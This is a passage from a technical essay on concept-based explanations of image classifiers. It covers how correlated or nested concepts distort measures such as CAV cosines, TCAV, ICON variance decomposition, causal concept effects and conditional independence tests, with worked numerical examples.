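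These numbers come from an old network, but later work still relies on them. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method with 16 channels per concept as one of its baselines. More recently, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders for language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. These autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features that are mostly zero, aiming for one feature per concept. A classifier still generally needed about ten features to recognise a concept as well as it could.

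### Cosine similarity of the CAVs

The cosine of the angle between two CAVs measures how far they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(v_C, v_D) = \frac{v_C \cdot v_D}{\lVert v_C\rVert\,\lVert v_D\rVert}$$

The cosine between two concept directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a layer with 100,352 cells, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of 0, so even a small value can be meaningful. A better baseline is the cosine between repeated CAVs for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept, each with different random negatives, and average the cosines over pairs that do not share a negative set.

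The result depends on how the analyst obtained the directions. Fong and Vedaldi trained one set of vectors to outline concepts and another to detect their presence, both in the same layer of AlexNet. The five concepts closest to "wheel" were quite different:

| Vectors trained to outline | Cosine with "wheel" | Vectors trained to detect presence | Cosine with "wheel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 0.86 | headlight | 0.66 |
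| motorbike | 0.66 | car | 0.53 |
| carriage | 0.54 | bicycle | 0.52 |
| wheelchair | 0.53 | road | 0.51 |
| water wheel | 0.48 | licence plate | 0.49 |

"Car" is the second-closest concept for detection but is not listed for outlining, where its cosine can be at most 0.48. This is probably because bodywork helps detect that a wheel is present, while outlining the wheel requires separating it from the bodywork around it. CAVs trained on whole photographs are more like the detection vectors, so they will tend to pick up whatever accompanies the concept.

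To study such associations, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a synthetic dataset of images containing several small shapes. Each shape has a colour, brightness, size, outline, texture, texture shift and position, and the researchers decide which combinations may occur. They trained networks on three versions, E1, E2 and E3, which differed only in the link between "red" and "triangle". In E1, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In E2, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours. In E3, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle.

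The cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in E1 and a small one in E2. In E3 it was almost as high as the cosine between repeated CAVs for "red". Concepts that exclude each other, such as "red" and "blue", often had negative cosines. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the "red" CAV also means "not blue" and "not green".

Simple geometry can produce such negative values. Suppose three colours are equally common and their average activations lie equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the negative examples are drawn at random, their average is the centre of the triangle. CAVs computed as differences of averages point from the centre to the corners, 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. For $K$ such concepts the cosine is $-1/(K-1)$, which gets closer to 0 as $K$ grows. Consistent with this, Nicolson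 and colleagues found weaker negative cosines in a version of Elements with more options for each property.

Two concepts can use the same channels even when the cosine between their CAVs is 0. The CAVs (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are perpendicular because their agreement on the first channel cancels their disagreement on the second. Visual-TCAV, which ignores negative entries, would still count the first channel twice. Full CAVs may also have little in common if the concepts use the same channels but appear in different positions, such as wheels on the left of the example photographs and cars on the right. Comparing pooled CAVs removes this problem.

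### Testing one concept's CAV on the other's examples

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement through examples instead of angles. Let $a_D^+$ be the activations for a positive example of concept $D$, and $a_D^-$ those for a negative example. The CAV of concept $C$ is entangled with $D$ if

$$a_D^+ \cdot v_C > a_D^- \cdot v_C \quad \text{for every } a_D^+ \text{ and } a_D^-$$

The CAV for "striped" is entangled with "red" if every red example matches that CAV better than any negative example for "red" does.

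A single exception breaks this condition, and CAVs rarely separate even their own examples perfectly. A more practical measure is the share of all pairs of positive and negative examples for which the inequality holds. A share near 0.5 means that the CAV does not respond to the other concept, and a share of 1 means that the formal condition is met. Unlike a cosine, this measure can change depending on which concept's CAV is tested on the other's examples. For example, a "car" CAV may respond to nearly every photograph of a wheel, while a "wheel" CAV responds less to photographs of cars whose wheels are out of view.

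In E1, the "red" CAV responded no more strongly to images of triangles than to random images. In E2 and E3, it responded more strongly to triangles, and the "triangle" CAV responded more strongly to red shapes.

This affected the TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues defined a class of striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant. With E1, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but with E2 "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used colour, because it made no errors on the 2,374 of 5,000 test images that contained striped triangles. This accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but it could still have treated red as extra evidence, because every red shape in E2 is a triangle.

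If most of the car photographs show wheels, an accurate "wheel" CAV will respond to them because of the wheels, so the test can't show whether the CAV also represents something else. The analyst should therefore repeat the test using only cars without visible wheels, and negative examples that also contain no wheels. If the "wheel" CAV still responds to the cars, it represents more than wheels.

### Overlap from the data and overlap in the network

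None of the five checks is enough on its own to determine whether the mixing of two concepts comes from the network or from the analyst's photographs. In Nicolson and colleagues' CAVs for a network trained on ordinary photographs, "hedge" was one of the concepts closest to "sidewalk". They attribute this to the example set, in which many of the hedges stood beside a path or road. Results on Elements don't settle the question, because the example images came from the same distribution as the training images. In E2, the examples of "red" were therefore presumably all triangles, and the network was trained on such images too.

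Rebuilding the CAVs with balanced examples can help separate these two sources of overlap. For "wheel", the positives would include wheels on carts and in workshops, and the negatives would include cars with their wheels hidden. If the overlap disappears, it came from the original examples. If it persists, the network probably represents the two concepts in partly the same way, and better examples won't remove the double count.

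Mueller and colleagues isolated the effect of the examples by leaving two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged. They generated 382,459 sentences, labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and repeated some to correlate two labels, such as "positive" and "science". They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on this data, as well as probes, which are linear classifiers like those behind CAVs. They scored each method by how closely its best feature for a concept tracked the true label.

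Probes held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse, although they remained the best method up to about 0.9. One sparse autoencoder, SpADE, also began to get worse at 0.5. Another, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, stayed stable up to a correlation of 1. The invented set of wheel photographs has a correlation of 0.8, which is in the range where probes had already got worse. Image classifiers may have a different threshold, but a correlation above 0.5 is a good reason to collect better examples.

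Heidemann and colleagues instead varied the training data. They used concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of labelled concepts and then use those predictions to choose a class. Each training image showed two to four solid shapes. In the test images, the shapes were uncorrelated. As the correlation between "torus" (a ring) and "icosphere" (a ball made of flat triangles) in the training data rose, the network continued to recognise the torus, but its accuracy on the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at lower correlations.

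The number of images that show only one of the two concepts may explain this. If each concept appears in half of 10,000 images, a correlation of 0.9 leaves about 500 such images, and a fifth of the data leaves only 100. At a correlation of 1 there are none, and accuracy was 43.1% for the icosphere and 99.5% for the torus. The network had learned the easier concept and used it as a substitute for the other. With cube and sphere, accuracy fell for both, to 66.1% and 78.4%.

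When "cube" always occurred with "torus", accuracy on "cylinder" also fell, to 77.2%, although cylinders were not correlated with either. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders rely on shared features, which the network did not learn properly once it could use the torus to predict cubes. Using a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 21.1 percentage points. Checking only the two concepts being compared can therefore miss a loss of accuracy caused by a third.

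An ordinary test set does not reveal this problem, because it has the same correlations as the training data. Heidemann and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy separately on two groups of images: those that show both concepts or neither, and those that show exactly one. Lower accuracy on the second group suggests that the network is using one concept to predict the other. For the bird photographs, the gap was largest for pairs with a correlation near 1 or −1. But strongly correlated pairs leave few images for the test. In a set of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images.

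The test can also mislead. The digits "1" and "2" on speed signs had a correlation of 0.64, and accuracy for "1" was about the same on both kinds of images, which suggested that the network had learned "1" properly. But when Heidemann and colleagues edited the "1" out of a sign, neither prediction changed much, while removing the "2" changed both. The network may have been using some other feature that pairwise correlations missed.

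Later layers can mix concepts that look separate in the layer under study. Mueller and colleagues found that most of their autoencoder features responded to only one concept. They then raised the feature most closely associated with a concept to five times its maximum and measured how the final layer's evidence for every concept changed. In each combination of model, autoencoder and correlation, the average change in the intended concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the total change in unrelated concepts. Yet when they raised two features together, the effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, so additive effects do not prove that the underlying concepts are separate.

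### Expected similarities and relative CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether related concepts depend on each other as expected. Before computing any cosines, an analyst can list the pairs that should be similar, such as "grass" and "field", and those that should be opposed or unrelated. An unexpected cosine is a reason to investigate the CAVs before interpreting their scores.

Nicolson and colleagues applied this advice to a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The concepts included regular and irregular blood vessels, which they expected to have negative or at least low cosine similarity. CAVs built with random negative examples had accuracies of only 50 to 65%, so they switched to negatives in which the feature was absent, which raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%. But the only concept that now had a positive cosine similarity with "regular vascular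 structures" was its supposed opposite, at 0.11. They concluded that the CAVs did not represent their labels and that the TCAV scores could not be interpreted.

They suspect that the shared negative examples are the cause, and the geometry supports this. If "regular", "irregular" and "absent" form an equilateral triangle, the CAVs from "absent" to the other two corners are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. With an equal mixture of all three as negatives, the same activations would give a cosine of −0.5. Both CAVs contrast skin that has visible vessels with skin that has none, so both partly represent the presence of vessels.

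A relative CAV removes this common part by using one concept as the negative set for the other. Kim and colleagues give random photographs only as an example of negatives, and their method works with any set. The analyst could contrast regular vessels with irregular ones, or brown hair with black hair. If CAVs are differences of averages, and $v_C$ and $v_D$ have the same negatives, those negatives cancel out:

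$$v_{C|D} = \bar a_C - \bar a_D = v_C - v_D$$

The relative CAV is sensitive to what distinguishes the two concepts but not to what they share, so it is useful for similar concepts, whose separate CAVs may be nearly identical. Some methods force a whole set of CAVs to be perpendicular to each other, which changes what each one represents.

The score of a relative CAV shows which of two concepts, $C$ or $D$, favours the class more, but not whether either is important. Before the CAV is scaled to length one, the sensitivity of the class to it is the sensitivity to $C$ minus the sensitivity to $D$. If these are 5 and 3, the difference is 2. It is also 2 if they are −3 and −5, in which case both concepts count against the class. If both are 5, the difference is 0, although both concepts matter a great deal.

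Relative TCAV scores can look additive. Swapping the two sets of examples reverses the CAV, so an image with a positive sensitivity to "brown rather than black" has a negative sensitivity to "black rather than brown". If the first comparison scores 0.8, the second scores 0.2, as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero. The scores sum to 1 because they come from the same comparison with its direction reversed, so 0.8 is not brown hair's share of the prediction.

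Relative CAVs work better for alternatives such as two hair colours, where each photograph normally shows one or the other, than for "car" and "wheel". Contrasting photographs of wheels with photographs of cars that have wheels gives a direction that points away from bodywork, because the wheels appear in both sets and largely cancel out. A class that depends on both concepts, such as "cab", could then have a negative sensitivity to "wheel rather than car".

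## Separating a concept's own importance from that of its correlates

Balanced example photographs can stop a CAV for "wheel" from pointing towards bodywork. But cars and wheels still occur together in the images the analyst wants to explain, so a score for one partly measures the other. Regression has the same problem when several correlated variables predict one outcome. Statisticians handle it by measuring separately how much a variable explains alone and how much it adds when the others are already included.

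A concept's marginal importance is what it accounts for when examined alone, and its conditional importance is what it accounts for beyond the other concepts listed. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) illustrates the difference with the class "dog". The concept "stick" can be marginally important, presumably because dogs in photographs often carry one, but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are on the list. TCAV and Visual-TCAV score each concept without reference to the others, so their scores are closer to marginal importance.

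### One output and two correlated concepts

Suppose that two concepts, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.6 across a dataset of images, and that a network's output equals concept 1 for every image. A common measure of importance is explained variance ($R^2$), the share of the output's variance that a linear prediction from the concepts reproduces. For a single concept, this is its squared correlation with the output, so concept 1 alone explains 1.00 of the variance and concept 2 alone explains 0.36.

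Together the two concepts explain 1.00. Without concept 1 the explained variance falls to 0.36, so concept 1 accounts for 0.64 beyond concept 2. Without concept 2 it stays at 1.00, so concept 2 adds nothing. The analyst can also add the concepts one at a time and give each the increase that it brings:

| Measure | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (marginal) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
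| Beyond the other (conditional) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| In sequence, concept 1 first | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| In sequence, concept 2 first | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Only the sequences sum to the total, and they assign 0.36 of it to different concepts. Either concept can predict this part of the output's variance, so marginal importance counts it twice and conditional importance leaves it out.

The data cannot show which concept should be credited with the shared 0.36, even though the output equals concept 1. Suppose concept 1 is "headlights on" and concept 2 is "night". If night causes drivers to switch on their headlights, making a scene darker by one unit would raise the output by 0.6 on average. If some third factor produced both concepts instead, changing concept 2 would not affect the output. The correlations are the same in both cases. Shapley values average over the two orders, which gives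 0.82 to concept 1 and 0.18 to concept 2, but this split is a compromise between the orders rather than a finding about the network.

Correlation can also lower marginal scores. If the output is concept 1 minus concept 2, with the same correlation of 0.6, each concept alone explains only 0.20 of the output's variance, but each adds 0.80 to the other. The marginal scores sum to 0.40 and the conditional scores to 1.60. Each concept predicts the output better once the other is known, because the two largely cancel in the output.

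### How ICON divides a layer's variance

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of accounting to the layers of a network. The method, short for Independent Canonical Concepts, divides the variance of a layer's activations among the listed concepts and reports the remainder. It requires a trained network and an auditing dataset, a set of images that were not used in training and have labels for every concept. The list also includes the outcome the network should predict, such as a diagnosis, as another variable.

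The calculation starts with two tables that have one row per image. Table $H$ holds the layer's activations and table $C'$ holds the concepts and the outcome, with every column scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A technique called partial least squares looks for a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as much as possible:

$$\max_{u,\,v}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\ C'v) \quad \text{with } \lVert u\rVert = \lVert v\rVert = 1$$

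The weighted sum $C'v$ is a latent concept, for example a lot of "car" mixed with some "wheel". The weighted sum $h = Hu$ is the corresponding activation pattern. The method subtracts from each table what its own weighted sum predicts, then repeats the search on what remains. The latent concepts are therefore uncorrelated with one another, and so are the activation patterns. The search stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

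Because the activation patterns are uncorrelated, their variances add up. For each pattern $h_i$, an ordinary regression on all the listed variables shows what share $R_i^2$ of its variance they explain. The explained part of the pattern, as a share of the layer's variance, is

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i = \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2\, \mathrm{Var}(h_i)\, R_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

where $\gamma_i$ lists how strongly each activation in the layer follows the pattern.

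The latent concepts are uncorrelated, but the named concepts inside them are not, so the shared variance still needs an owner. ICON ranks the variables by their squared weights in $v_i$, adds them to the regression in that order and gives each one the increase in explained variance. Statisticians call these increases sequential, or Type I, sums of squares. Adding a concept's increases over all patterns gives its importance, and the importances satisfy

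$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

The remainder $\sigma^2$ is the unexplained share. It contains the effects of concepts missing from the list and anything the layer encodes in a way a linear method cannot capture.

In the example with a correlation of 0.6, if the layer is the output itself and the outcome variable is left out, the weights in $v$ are proportional to 1 and 0.6. Concept 1 therefore goes first and receives 1.00, and concept 2 receives 0. Strictly, only the last concept in the order has a score conditional on all the other concepts, although Rane and colleagues describe all their scores this way. Concept 1's score here is its marginal importance because it goes first.

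### Simulated images with known causes

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images, for which they knew the right answer. The simulator drew coloured shapes from 16 attributes. One attribute carried a true signal about the outcome, standing in for a sign of disease that nobody has labelled. The other 15 each depended on a different concept. Two of these concepts were confounders, which influenced both the image and the outcome, as a patient's sex might. The other 13 influenced only the image. Another 85 concepts did not influence the image, so their true importance to the network was zero, but 60 of them were correlated at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15 that influenced the image.

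They trained 90 networks, covering six versions of the causal links, five architectures and three random starting points. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that comes from setting the concept to its different values. Each scoring method received 500 images and 30 of the 100 concepts. To measure error, they scaled the true scores and the estimated scores so that each set summed to 1, then took half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means complete disagreement.

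ICON was compared with seven other methods. Four came from regression: marginal importance, conditional importance, importance averaged over orders, and squared regression coefficients. The other three were the predictive accuracy of linear probes and two versions of TCAV.

| Layer | Error of ICON | Lowest error among the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal importance) |
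| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (conditional importance) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (conditional importance) |

The improvement in the hidden layers came mainly from the concepts with no influence. As their correlation with a true cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance they received grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, 8 to 16 with marginal importance and at most 1.2 with ICON. Conditional importance did not grow with the correlation, but even at a correlation of 0 it was at least three times ICON's score for these concepts. One likely reason is that every extra variable in a regression fits some noise. In the layer just before the logit, conditional importance needed about 5,000 images to match ICON, whose error levelled off at about 250 images. At the logit, the simpler score was slightly better.

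Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of the error of the probes and TCAV comes from a difference in scale, because those scores were never shares of variance. A more important limitation is that the simulator drew all the true causes independently, so no two of them were correlated. Each group of correlated concepts therefore contained one true cause and some concepts that were not causes, and giving the shared variance to the strongest member of such a group is usually correct.

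A small change in the network can then produce a large change in the explanation. Suppose the logit is concept 1 plus 0.9 times concept 2, and the correlation between them is again 0.6. The two concepts matter almost equally, with conditional importances of 0.22 and 0.18. ICON would give concept 1 all of the shared 0.60, so the scores would be 0.82 and 0.18. At a correlation of 0.9, they would be 0.96 and 0.04. If the correlation stayed at 0.6 but the factor for concept 2 rose from 0.9 to 1.1, the order would reverse and the scores would be 0.18 and 0.82.

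Rane and colleagues call their rule a convention, which they chose to reduce false alarms when screening for shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not a sound basis for the decision, such as a ruler in photographs of tumours. The drawback of the rule is that a weaker true cause can score near zero. The weights in $v_i$ show which concepts share variance, so analysts should publish them alongside ICON scores.

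### Skin lesions with an artifact the network never saw

The second experiment used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin conditions. Rane and colleagues added the dark border of a microscope lens to 0 to 90% of the melanoma images and trained one network at each of ten levels. The nine networks trained with this artifact were 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate on images containing it than on clean images, which indicates how much each relied on it. The artifact's share of ICON's scores at the logits rose accordingly, from about 0 to 43%.

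They then audited the network that had never seen the lens, using sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. The share from linear probes rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%. In a second test, they added a timestamp, absent from all the training images, to photographs that already contained the lens, and audited a network that did rely on the lens. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1%. One version of TCAV gave it about 9%, and the other gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the set of images.

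These results show that correlation in the auditing data does not by itself produce a high ICON score. They do not show whether it can hide a real shortcut, because Rane and colleagues measured the response to real shortcuts on a set where the correlation between lens and melanoma was only 0.30. At 0.94, the lens and the outcome would share most of their variance, and the lens would get no credit for that shared variance if the outcome had the larger weight. The assumed true importance of zero is also an approximation, because a network can react to a dark border even if it never saw one in training.

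The percentages in these tests exclude the variance left unexplained. Rane and colleagues show that share for two networks, where the listed concepts and classes left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer, and roughly 42% and 55% at the logits. ICON can't yet separate the part due to missing concepts from the part due to non-linear encoding.

### Brain scans

In the third experiment nobody knew the right answer, so Rane and colleagues checked ICON's scores with other tests. One network could recognise binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed more of the variance at the output to sex than to any other concept, and almost none to binge drinking once it had accounted for sex. When the researchers trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports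 the idea that the first network had mostly learned to recognise sex.

A second network estimated people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to age and under 1% to the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. Linear probes also gave high scores to employment status, sex and household income, all of which can be related to age. Rane and colleagues took the five highest-scoring concepts other than age from each method, eight in total, and tested them in two ways.

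They first compared the network's error in two matched groups of people, one in which a concept was unrelated to age and one in which the usual relation held. A network that used the concept as a stand-in for age should do worse in the first group. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.069 years. But they could not construct suitable groups for two of the eight concepts, including employment status, the probes' highest-ranked concept.

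The other check tested whether the estimate still depended on each concept, given age and the other seven concepts. It did for the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, the three that ICON ranked highest after age, though with tiny scores of between 0.001 and 0.004. It did not for the three that only the probes had ranked highly. This agreement between ICON and the test is encouraging but not surprising, because both measure what a concept adds to the others, whereas a probe measures only whether the layer contains the information. Systolic blood pressure, which was in the top five for both ICON and the probes, narrowly missed the significance threshold, with a p-value of 0.0065 against 0.00625.

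### Variance in a layer and the share of a prediction

ICON's additive scores split the variance of a layer across a dataset among concepts, with a stated remainder, but much of a hidden layer's variance may never affect the output. In the simulation, the 13 concepts that influenced only the image had 72 to 84% of the true importance two layers before the logit, but only 1 to 2% at the logit. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers to check whether it persists to the output. The lens artifact, for example, appeared in the early layers of both the network that used it and the network trained without it, but persisted to the predictions only in the first.

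ICON also needs many images, because it divides the variance of a logit across a dataset. It can't divide the logit for one photograph of a cab, and a concept that appears in every image of the auditing dataset explains none of the variance, however much the network depends on it. All the evidence for ICON comes from the paper that introduced it. That paper describes ICON as a way of nominating concepts for further testing, which is a reasonable use.

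### Changing one concept and watching the output

An experiment can break a correlation instead of dividing it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, propose to change a concept in the image, keep everything else fixed and measure the change in the output. For a concept $C$ that is present (1) or absent (0), a classifier $f$ and images $I$, the effect is

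$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

The notation $do(C = 1)$ means that the experimenter puts the concept into the image instead of selecting images that already contain it. Selected images also contain whatever usually accompanies the concept. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, but erasing the cars barely changes the output for "bicycle". The effect of "car" on that output is therefore close to zero, although many other methods would give "car" high importance. In the earlier two-concept example, raising concept 2 while holding concept 1 fixed has no effect, and there is no shared part left to assign.

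Goyal and colleagues tested this idea on datasets in which they could edit the images exactly. In one, a network had to tell horizontal from vertical bars, and the concept was the colour red. In another, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. The first column gives the percentage of images with the concept in each of the two classes:

| Dataset | True effect | Estimate with generated images | Images with the concept minus images without | TCAV |
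|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60 and 40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes, 60 and 40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes, 99 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The network doesn't use colour, but colour's TCAV score of 0.76, well above the neutral value of 0.5, suggests that it matters. In a further test, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, and the network still didn't use colour. When those proportions were 99% and 1%, it relied on colour considerably. The correlation in the data therefore doesn't show how much a network uses a concept.

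Most photographs can't be edited this neatly. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code and, in their version, the class and concept labels. Changing only the concept label produces a pair of images that should differ only in the concept. The estimates in the table come from pairs generated from random codes. A second version encodes a real image and rebuilds it with the concept label reversed, so it can also estimate the effect for a single photograph. It was much less accurate in the most correlated datasets, giving 0.30 instead of 0.58 for the bars and 0.35 instead of 0.69 for the scenes.

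The generator learns from correlated images too, so it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless concept, added to images at random, should have almost none. On a dataset of coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible maximum of about 0.2, and changing the meaningless concept had an effect of 0.003. A failed check suggests that the estimate is wrong, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong. For blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, the true effect was not available, but the estimates were close to those from a different image generator. Two generators that learn from similar data can still make the same mistake.

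Even exact effects may not sum to the prediction. Suppose a network predicts "cab" if it detects either a roof sign or a chequered stripe, and every cab in the dataset has both. Erasing either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so each has zero effect, but erasing both would change it. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues mention that this fails for concepts that exclude each other, and it also fails for nested concepts such as a car and its wheels.

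Later research extended the approach to text. *CEBaB* (2022) distinguishes the effect of changing a concept in one text from the average effect over many. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a language model rewrites questions to remove a concept or change its value, and the analyst observes how another model's answers change. To make estimates from limited data, the method assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size within a dataset. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses such edits to grade other explanation methods. It measures how far their scores are from the reference effects and whether they rank the effects correctly, which is often what users need.

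### Effects that pass through other concepts

An edit can also include the consequences of a change, so making a scene rainy might also make the road wet. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a model that handles images and text identifies which other concepts an edit would affect, and an image generator then changes those too. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator that lets users switch concepts on and off while respecting the correlations between features. These edits measure a different effect from CaCE. If night causes drivers to switch on their headlights, the effect of "night" in the earlier example is 0.6 when the headlights can change with it and 0 when they are held fixed. An explanation should state which effect it reports.

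*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to predict both the concepts and the original network's output, and builds the relations between concepts into it. The analyst supplies these relations as a causal graph, whose arrows show which concepts influence which others and the output. The graph can come from experts or from an algorithm that infers causes from data. To score a concept for one image, the method sets it first to present and then to absent, and adds up the absolute changes in the predicted output. Moreira and colleagues call each change a total effect, but they also write that the other concept predictions stay fixed during this step. Taken literally, this would exclude any effect that passes through another concept.

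They tested the method on a network that recognises warblers in photographs of birds and on networks that detect fraudulent purchases. For the warblers, the second network reproduced the original network's output with an average error of about 6 percentage points when each arrow had one fixed strength, and about 1 point when the strengths could vary by image. However, the more flexible version takes the original output as one of its inputs, which partly explains its accuracy.

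Copying the output closely also does not show that the causal effects are right. In the two-concept example, an arrow from concept 1 to concept 2 fits the data exactly as well as the reverse arrow, but the total effect of concept 2 is 0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Moreira and colleagues also require that the listed concepts fully explain the network's behaviour, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

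### Testing whether a concept adds anything

Teneggi and Sulam ask narrower, yes-or-no questions and control the rate of false alarms. Their marginal test checks whether the network's output is statistically independent of a concept. Their conditional test checks whether the output is independent of the concept given the values of all the other listed concepts. A third test checks, for a single image, whether fixing one more concept at its observed value changes the distribution of outputs. All three work on the original network and don't require it to depend linearly on the concepts.

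To run the conditional test for "stick", the analyst keeps each image's output and its values for "tail" and "paws", but replaces its value for "stick" with one drawn at random from images with similar tails and paws. If "stick" adds nothing, the real and altered records follow the same distribution. The test then places a series of bets on telling them apart. It starts with a wealth of $K_0 = 1$ and updates it after each bet:

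$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\, \kappa_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the stake and $\kappa_t$ the payoff, both between −1 and 1. If the concept adds nothing, the average payoff is zero, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence that the concept matters. Stronger dependence usually takes fewer bets to detect, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how soon the wealth reaches 20, without assigning them shares.

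On simulated data with known distributions, false alarms stayed within the 5% limit. One version of the conditional test, which compared only linear features of the records, failed to detect any dependence, however strong. For real images, the analyst must estimate how each concept varies given the others, and the false-alarm guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

Another experiment shows how this kind of importance differs from a causal effect. Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits in images, with over 99% accuracy. In the images they generated, the number of green fives affected the number of red threes, but only if there were orange threes. In single images with orange threes, the test found that the number of green fives was important to the predicted number of red threes. A heatmap method highlighted only the red threes, which Teneggi and Sulam regard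 as a weakness of heatmaps. But a network this accurate presumably relies on the red threes themselves, so erasing a green five would not change its count of red threes. The dependence comes from how the images were made, and the test detects it because the actual number of red threes was not among the concepts it held fixed.

They also applied the tests to eight models that relate images to text, using photographs of animals and 20 attributes per species, half of which the species lacked. For each species they compared the ten highest-ranked attributes with the annotations. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for the marginal test and 0.57 for the conditional test. The marginal test's higher score does not show that it is more faithful to the models, because the annotations record which attributes an animal has, and a model need not use an attribute that is predictable from the others.

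Conditional importance can also miss a concept the network uses because of what else is on the analyst's list. If "wheel" and "tyre" have identical labels, neither adds information once the other is known, so the conditional test will find both unimportant even if the network depends entirely on wheels. ICON would give the whole score to one of them, chosen arbitrarily. Removing "tyre" from the list would make "wheel" important again without any change to the network.

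## Scoring a part and its whole, or a kind and its subkind

More images can help separate two correlated concepts if some show one without the other. When one concept contains the other, such images may be impossible to find. For example, every photograph of a car also shows a vehicle, and every photograph of a whole car also shows its parts.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, have a useful term here. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. For example, a language model can change the language of a sentence and the sex of its subject independently. Nested concepts fail this test in different ways, depending on whether one is a part or a subkind of the other:

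| Combination | "Wheel" and "car" | "Car" and "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | An ordinary photograph of a car | Any photograph of a car |
| Only the containing concept | A car with its wheels off or out of view | A lorry |
| Only the contained concept | A bicycle, or loose wheels | Impossible |
| Neither | An empty road | An empty road |

A conditional score for "car" changes the car while holding the wheels fixed. It compares a photograph of a car with an image of four wheels in the same places and nothing between them. The network has probably never seen such an image, so its output is weak evidence of how it uses cars in ordinary photographs. A photograph of a bicycle also shows wheels without a car, but it doesn't show what remains when the car is removed from the original photograph. A conditional score for "vehicle" that holds "car" fixed is impossible even in principle, because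 no image can contain a car without containing a vehicle.

### Removing the wheels and removing the car

Suppose the "cab" logit for a photograph is 12 (the numbers here are invented). When an analyst erases the wheels and fills the gaps with road, the logit falls by 2. When the analyst instead erases the whole car from the original photograph, the logit falls by 9. The sum of the two effects, 11, is meaningless, because erasing the car also erased its wheels. The car's 9 already includes the wheels' 2, and the remaining 7 is the effect of erasing the rest of the car once the wheels are gone.

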